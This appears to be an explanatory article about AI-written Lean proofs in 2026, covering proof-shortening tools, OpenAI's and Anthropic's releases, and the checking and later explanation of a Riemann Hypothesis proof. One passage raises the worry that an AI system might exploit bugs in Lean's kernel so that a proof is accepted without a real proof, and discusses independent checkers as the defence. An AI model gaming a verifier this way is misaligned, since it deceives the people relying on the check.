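Even a large reduction may leave a proof too long to read. ProofOptimizer cut Seed-Prover's proof of the first Olympiad problem from 36,478 tokens to 20,506. Shorter proofs often run faster, but Gu and colleagues found some that ran much slower because a brute-force check of many cases had replaced a quicker argument.

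Neither tool's results include a test on readers, and Bourigault explicitly makes no claim that the output is more readable. ProofOptimizer's measure of length ignores comments, so deleting a helpful comment doesn't change the measured length. Deleting a fact that the proof never uses almost certainly helps a reader, but deleting an intermediate value because a tactic can do without it often doesn't. A token count treats both as improvements.

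### Rearranging proofs into lemmas

Refactoring code means reorganizing it without changing what it does. *Proof-Refactor* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to Lean proofs. The system picks out useful fragments of a finished proof, generalizes them into lemmas, proves the lemmas, and rewrites the main proof to use them.

Their main example is a 1968 Putnam problem. It asks for a proof that, for any sequence K₀, K₁, K₂, … of compact sets of rational numbers, some compact set of rationals lies inside none of them. For each n, there is a rational qₙ within 1/(n + 1) of 0 but outside Kₙ. The points qₙ approach 0, so together with 0 they form a compact set. That set can't lie inside any Kₙ, because it contains qₙ.

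The original Lean proof has 86 lines, many of which prove from first principles that the set is compact. An ordinary coding agent with instructions for refactoring moved that block into a lemma of its own and saved two lines. Proof-Refactor reduced the proof to 52 lines with two more general lemmas:

- Every nonempty open set of rationals contains a point outside any given compact set.
- If the nth term of a sequence is always within 1/(n + 1) of x, the sequence converges to x.

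A standard library result then gives compactness in one line, and the main proof follows the informal argument closely. Here the shorter proof is also clearer, because each removed block was replaced by a statement a mathematician would recognize.

On 96 PutnamBench proofs, a language model gave Proof-Refactor an average readability score of 4.18, compared with 3.67 for the ordinary agent. The model also gave it a higher score on 12 proofs from the 2025 Putnam competition, even though it removed fewer words (4.5 percent against 8.3 percent). When people reviewed 28 of the problems, they chose the same winner as the model in 75 percent of cases, where guessing would give about 50 percent. In a follow-up experiment, Proof-Refactor had a higher average score than the proofs it was compared with but lost on 52.2 percent of the problems. Fu and colleagues say that their evaluation can't replace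 a large-scale review by experts.

A reader who only wants to know what Lean has verified can skip the proof and read the statement. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) found that in ten proofs released by OpenAI, the statements fill 223 lines, or 0.263 percent of the Lean code. They are quick to read, but it takes longer to judge whether they match the intended theorems. For one conjecture about von Neumann algebras, judging this requires a specialist in that field who also reads Lean fluently. A shorter proof would not make the judgement easier.

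### Showing both layers and translating Lean into prose

Several tools show the prose and the code together. Verso Blueprints does this for blueprints, and Alectryon supports documents that combine a proof's code with its explanation. Such tools can help a reader find the formal version of a lemma. But unless someone has compared the two versions, a link between them shows only that an author or a model thought they belonged together.

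In *Explorable Proofs*, linking the informal proof to the Lean proof failed for the theorem that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n. The informal proof factors n² − 1 as (n + 1)(n − 1), while the Lean proof substitutes n = 2k + 1, so some sentences have no matching code. Even in one of the proofs used in the study, the system recovered only 19 of the 22 dependencies between steps.

If a proof exists only in Lean, a language model can write the prose afterwards. LeanSide does this for single claims, and the experts traced very few errors to that stage. One mistranslation came from it alone, and three came from both directions of translation. A whole proof is harder because the model has to decide which steps matter most to the argument and explain why they are there, and it may write a fluent description of a more familiar proof instead.

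The green mark can make such an error more convincing. Kambhamettu and colleagues consider errors in the worked-out mathematics the most serious failure of their system, since its formal backing may give them "unwarranted credibility". To reduce the risk, Lean calculates the numbers and software inserts them into the text, but a language model still writes the sentences around them. They suggest that teachers check the important proofs before students see them.

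Verbose Lean and Waterproof avoid the translation. Students write proofs in a restricted language that resembles ordinary mathematical prose, and the proof assistant checks that text directly. But students have to use phrases the software accepts, a restriction that LeanSide's free-form input was meant to remove.

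## Autumn 2026: research proofs published as prose, as Lean code or as both

The students in those studies worked with proofs short enough to read in one sitting. In the second half of 2026, AI companies released proofs of research theorems, including some of the most famous in mathematics, and several were far too long for anyone to read. Not every release had both layers:

| Theorem | Who released it | Prose proof | Lean proof |
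| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hundreds of research results | OpenAI | 722 papers | Code with about 45% of the papers |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Anthropic | Already in the literature | 13 million lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Axiom | Already in the literature | Statement imports over 250,000 lines |
| Riemann Hypothesis | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude | None at release | 17.4 million lines |
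| Generalized Riemann Hypothesis | Alessandro Masullo, without AI | Unfinished draft of about 940 pages | None |

### Papers with and without code

OpenAI released its papers in October. Kevin Buzzard, writing on Xena, counts 722. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results and Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* counts 377, so the total depends on what qualifies as a result. Three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error. None of them had Lean code, and Lean is good at catching this kind of error.

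Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers the corollary impressive, but someone who sees a famous conjecture beside code that compiles could easily conclude that Lean has checked the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that it had. Buzzard's impression is that the company released what it had at the time, including some incomplete formalizations.

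Other people have started to add missing Lean proofs. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) is about using measurements on an object's surface to work out how well its inside conducts electricity. OpenAI's Lean code in this area covers a case in which the measurements don't determine the answer. The paper adds a Lean proof of a different theorem, in which they do. It also lists similar work by others, such as Joris Roos's formalization of an estimate in harmonic analysis, which followed a blueprint based on OpenAI's prose argument.

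One researcher directly used OpenAI's Lean formalization of a theorem about the zeta function to prove results about class numbers, which measure how badly unique factorization fails in certain number systems. Later proofs can use a Lean theorem even if nobody has read its proof.

The prose let mathematicians examine the ideas. One of OpenAI's papers proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis, in 49 pages. Within weeks, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante. Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof combined many ideas people had already toyed with.

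Authors can prevent confusion by stating what Lean has checked, and the number theory paper *On the number of elite primes* (2026) has a section that does this. Lean has verified the paper's theorems, but some of them assume known results or consequences of the generalized Riemann Hypothesis that the code doesn't prove. The command `#print axioms` still gives a clean result for all 110 theorems in the code, because it doesn't report assumptions that are part of a theorem's statement. The section also discloses that the Lean proof of Lemma 2.3 uses a different method from the paper's proof, which relies on functions called characters.

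### Four tests for "checked in Lean"

Buzzard proposes four questions to ask before accepting that Lean has verified a theorem, especially if an AI system wrote the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies them under four headings, which amount to these tests:

1. The formal statement matches the informal theorem.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement, and not another that resembles it.
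4. The proof is valid according to independent checkers as well as Lean's own kernel.

The third test is necessary because Lean lets users define their own notation, so a familiar-looking line may not have its usual meaning. Buzzard stresses that nobody has yet applied all the tests to many of the OpenAI papers, though he has no reason to expect failures.

For some theorems, checking that the formal statement is correct takes a lot of work. When Buzzard wrote, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting code because mathlib lacked the concepts it needed. Axiom's classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, has the same difficulty. The theorem is that each of these groups belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.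 Mathlib doesn't define most of the sporadic groups. Axiom's statement takes its definitions from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and anyone who wants to be sure of the statement has to read about 5,600 lines of those definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If Tau Ceti defined a sporadic group wrongly, the list would probably omit the real group, the theorem would be false, and no valid proof could exist. The reasoning is good but doesn't cover every error. If a definition were so loose that many groups satisfied it, the formal theorem would be easier to prove than the real one, so someone still needs to read the 5,600 lines.

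The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, fits on one line, although Buzzard's example of a false version shows that even one line needs care. The difficulty was compiling the proof. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of code, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

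According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Claude took about eleven days in August to write the Lean proof, which contains no `sorry` and depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Mathematicians have had a prose proof since the 1990s, so nobody needed a new explanation of why the theorem is true. Anthropic's timeline includes milestones named after parts of the existing literature, such as Taylor–Wiles primes, so Claude probably followed at least the outline of the known proof. The two proofs may not match at every step, but a reader who wants to understand the theorem can read the literature instead of the code.

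### The Riemann Hypothesis: a proof released only as code

The Riemann Hypothesis had no such literature to fall back on. It dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is given by

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

when the real part of s is greater than 1, and which extends to every other complex number except s = 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. If so, the number of primes up to n stays very close to a known estimate.

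On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to a family of related functions. He published a four-page note and a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. According to Understanding AI, this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. The work ran from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

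Alpöge gave no prose proof. Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* reports that this was because the proof was very long and he thought it improper to publish an illegible AI-written text as it stood. He said he felt guilty about releasing the result without an explanation and promised to write one. He said he couldn't bear to wait any longer because the problem had obsessed him since childhood.

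Many reports state that Alpöge had produced a prose version of 250,000 pages. MeteoWeb and The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* present this as fact. But according to WIRED's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, he later explained that the number was a joke. He also conceded that the Lean code, though it compiled, contained a lot of obvious rubbish.

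His note does contain a hint of the method. thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a passage that traces the argument to Stepanov's proof of a version of the Riemann Hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's proof uses a function that vanishes many times at every point you want to count. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with repetition. If it has N different zeros and each counts m times, then N·m ≤ D, so N is at most D/m, and a large m gives a strong bound.

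A polynomial's repeated zeros are easy to recognize because its derivative is also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivative, and Alpöge writes that multiplicity is hard to find among them. As a substitute, he used theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. To study the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X theta lifts, each imitating one unit of multiplicity. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians. A specialist can see from it where the central idea lies, but the note doesn't explain how to carry it out.

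Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, after he had guided it to the right setting. According to MeteoWeb, he then had to catch up with parts of the argument before he could teach them in seminars.

### What a day of checking established

By 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities had declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, endorsed the communities' statement. According to the statement, the proof passes all four of Buzzard's tests.

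The first test was unusually easy because Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann Hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had carefully reviewed before anyone had a proof. Nobody had to read thousands of lines of Alpöge's definitions to know what he claimed. For the second test, dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same export file, a record of the proof in the form the kernel checks.

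For the third, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and imported only mathlib. Two tools then confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. One was comparator, which Lean's manual recommends for AI-written proofs. It also rejects any proof that uses an axiom not on its user's list. Finally, Lean's kernel and several other checkers examined the export file. That file can't run commands, so malicious code hidden in the original library couldn't have interfered with these checks.

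Using several checkers matters more than it used to. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found a short burst of them in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. Some users worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen any AI agent try this without being told to. But the risk grows with the length of the proof, because nobody can read through millions of lines looking for something suspicious.

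Independent checkers reduce the risk because programmers wrote them separately, in different languages, and are unlikely to have made the same mistake. Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection called the Lean Kernel Arena. They could still share an error if Lean's logic itself were flawed. To address this, Breitner had just created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Con-leche and a similar checker, con-ron, both accepted Alpöge's proof. Their guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, as nearly all of mathematics does.

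This is stronger evidence than most published theorems have. James Maynard, a Fields Medalist at Oxford, was already "98 or 99 percent certain" of the proof before the checks were complete, according to a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* He was cautious about whether the code proved the intended theorem, and the first and third tests resolved that question. The checks didn't require trusting Anthropic, which had listed its shares on the stock market the day before the announcement.

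None of the tests concerned the argument itself. The communities' statement ends by looking forward to work that will help explain the new ideas.

### Writing the missing explanation

That work began at once. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes most of the attempts up to the end of November:

| Attempt | Who made it, and how | What checking the sources report |
| --- | --- | --- |
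| Blueprint linking Alpöge's outline to names in the code | GitHub user jae-63, by search and partial reading | None |
| Map of all 175,187 files | pengowray, with some labels by a language model | File and line counts match other checks |
| Lean proofs of 76,000 and about 300,000 lines | Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude | Shortened proof passed independent computer checks |
| Analysis in 15 steps | Michael Rubinstein, University of Waterloo | None |
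| Exposition of 1,687 pages | The rh-lean-roadmap project, with much AI help | No full independent review by people |
| Exposition of 1,155 pages | Bartosz Naskręcki, with much AI help | No full independent review by people |
| Article translating the whole proof | A team in Zagreb, with heavy use of AI | None |
| Note of six pages | Olga Holtz, University of California, Berkeley | None |

The map and the blueprint help readers decide where to look in the code but can't show them what the proof does. pengowray's *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* draws each file as a rectangle and colours it by area of mathematics. A program guessed each file's area, and a language model that read the files agreed only about half the time. The main claim takes up only two files. One states four propositions, and the other proves them and mathlib's own version of the Riemann Hypothesis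 by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185 files. The files average about 99 lines. The map also shows where jae-63's blueprint places each step of Alpöge's outline, but pengowray warns that the blueprint is "one reader's interpretation".

Shortening the code made a bigger difference. Alpöge had predicted that others would massively simplify the argument, and on 25 November, five days after the announcement, Sernau's team published a version with 99.6 percent fewer lines. They also published a more readable version, about four times as long. Both are still very long, but a group of specialists could divide 300,000 lines among themselves.

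The reduction also shows that the length of machine-written code is a poor guide to the mathematics. The original has about 15,000 lines of Lean per page of Naskręcki's exposition, while the shortest version has about 66. Any de Bruijn factor for this theorem would depend mostly on the choice of Lean proof.

Rubinstein's analysis is probably the most useful for a mathematician who wants the main idea. According to Root.cz, it connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, and one of its central ideas is a conflict between divisibility and size. For example, a whole number divisible by 2¹⁰ is either 0 or at least 1,024 in size, so if you can show that it is smaller than that, it must be 0. The proof constructs objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large, and this conflict eventually produces the exponent ½ in the hypothesis.

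The long expositions try to cover every step. According to Root.cz, Naskręcki's and the rh-lean-roadmap project's let a reader follow the argument and connect it to the verified code. The Zagreb team, led by Siniša Slijepčević, used its own AI platform, Aleph, and says it finished in a few days. Slijepčević told srednja.hr (*Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*) that the team's exposition seemed to be the first prose account of the whole proof. He also said the team had given the proof a much clearer logical structure, which he considered more important than the translation.

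Readers need a clearer structure, but prose restructured for them no longer follows the code that the checkers accepted. The formal proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the Zagreb article or the long expositions are correct, and a reader of 1,155 pages would struggle to notice a wrong step. Nobody appears to have tested the expositions sentence by sentence, as Mao and colleagues did with Euclid.

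Holtz's note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, is the shortest account, at six pages where others take more than a thousand. MeteoWeb reports that she published it on 2 December and drew on the original proof, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's analysis. It describes the note as setting out the logical core of the argument without the computational detail. Readers can learn the proof's strategy from the note but can't use it to check the proof.

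It is uncertain how much work remains. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, told WIRED that a joint effort could produce a readable proof of under 10,000 pages, and possibly under 1,000. WIRED expected mathematicians to need months to understand the argument. The existing expositions are already close to 1,000 pages, but none has yet had the reviews to show that people can read and understand it, as Saha's estimate requires.

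On 29 November, Axiom announced a Lean proof extending the result to the zeta functions of certain number fields. An independent check found that the proof compiles and relies on three extra axioms that stand for theorems in the literature. Someone still has to compare each axiom with the theorem it represents, since a mistake in one could invalidate the whole proof. Root.cz cautions that the extension isn't fully confirmed until that is done.

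### Can the explanation wait?

Releasing the Lean proof first let mathematicians know within a day that Alpöge's proof was correct, when hardly anyone knew how it worked. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released Masullo's draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, the product of almost 12 years of work without AI. Brian Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, called the draft credible and without major gaps, but Masullo himself said it wasn't fit for submission or dissemination. Mathematicians could begin reading Masullo's argument immediately, but several days later they still couldn't say whether it was correct.

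That knowledge is immediately useful because many published theorems assume the Riemann Hypothesis, and a valid proof makes them unconditional, however obscure the proof is. It also lets people spend months working out how to explain the argument without fearing that a fatal error will waste their time. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, called the announcement one of "historic significance". Maynard told *Nature* that the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understand it. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes both.

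The critics didn't dispute that the theorem was true. Radziwiłł told *Quanta Magazine* that mathematics is about the question "why?", which the release didn't answer at all. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal told *Nature* that Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account before announcing anything. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand.

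These complaints reflect a view that proofs should help people understand mathematics. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* cites a 1994 essay in which the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians should measure success by whether they help people think more clearly about mathematics, not by whether they meet a quota of theorems. Saha told WIRED that knowing a proof exists is different from understanding it, and that understanding it could lead to new areas of mathematics and new conjectures. Terence Tao, another Fields Medalist, compared the approach to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves the land barren. He said that mathematicians had so far learned "almost nothing" from the proof.

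Tao's criticism was fair when the release consisted of a short note and 17 million lines of code. It seems weaker after Rubinstein's analysis, which identifies a mechanism that other number theorists can study. But the Riemann Hypothesis attracts more attention than any other problem in mathematics, and many people were willing to set aside other work to explain its proof. An ordinary result among OpenAI's hundreds may not attract that effort, so if its authors don't supply a readable argument, perhaps nobody will.

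Authors can sometimes supply both a prose proof and a Lean proof from the start. In August, Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis but found a smaller result about the zeta function. According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied the work until they understood the new results and how they related to earlier research. Meanwhile, Claude and another employee, Eric Easley, produced a Lean proof that passed comparator.

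The November proof was much longer, so understanding it to the same degree before release would probably have taken months. But Sernau, who works at Anthropic and used Claude, shortened it with his team in less than a week. If Alpöge had waited for them, mathematicians would have started with 300,000 fairly readable lines. But Rubinstein, Naskręcki, Holtz and the Zagreb team all worked from public code, so a long private delay would have kept out the people who did most to explain the proof.
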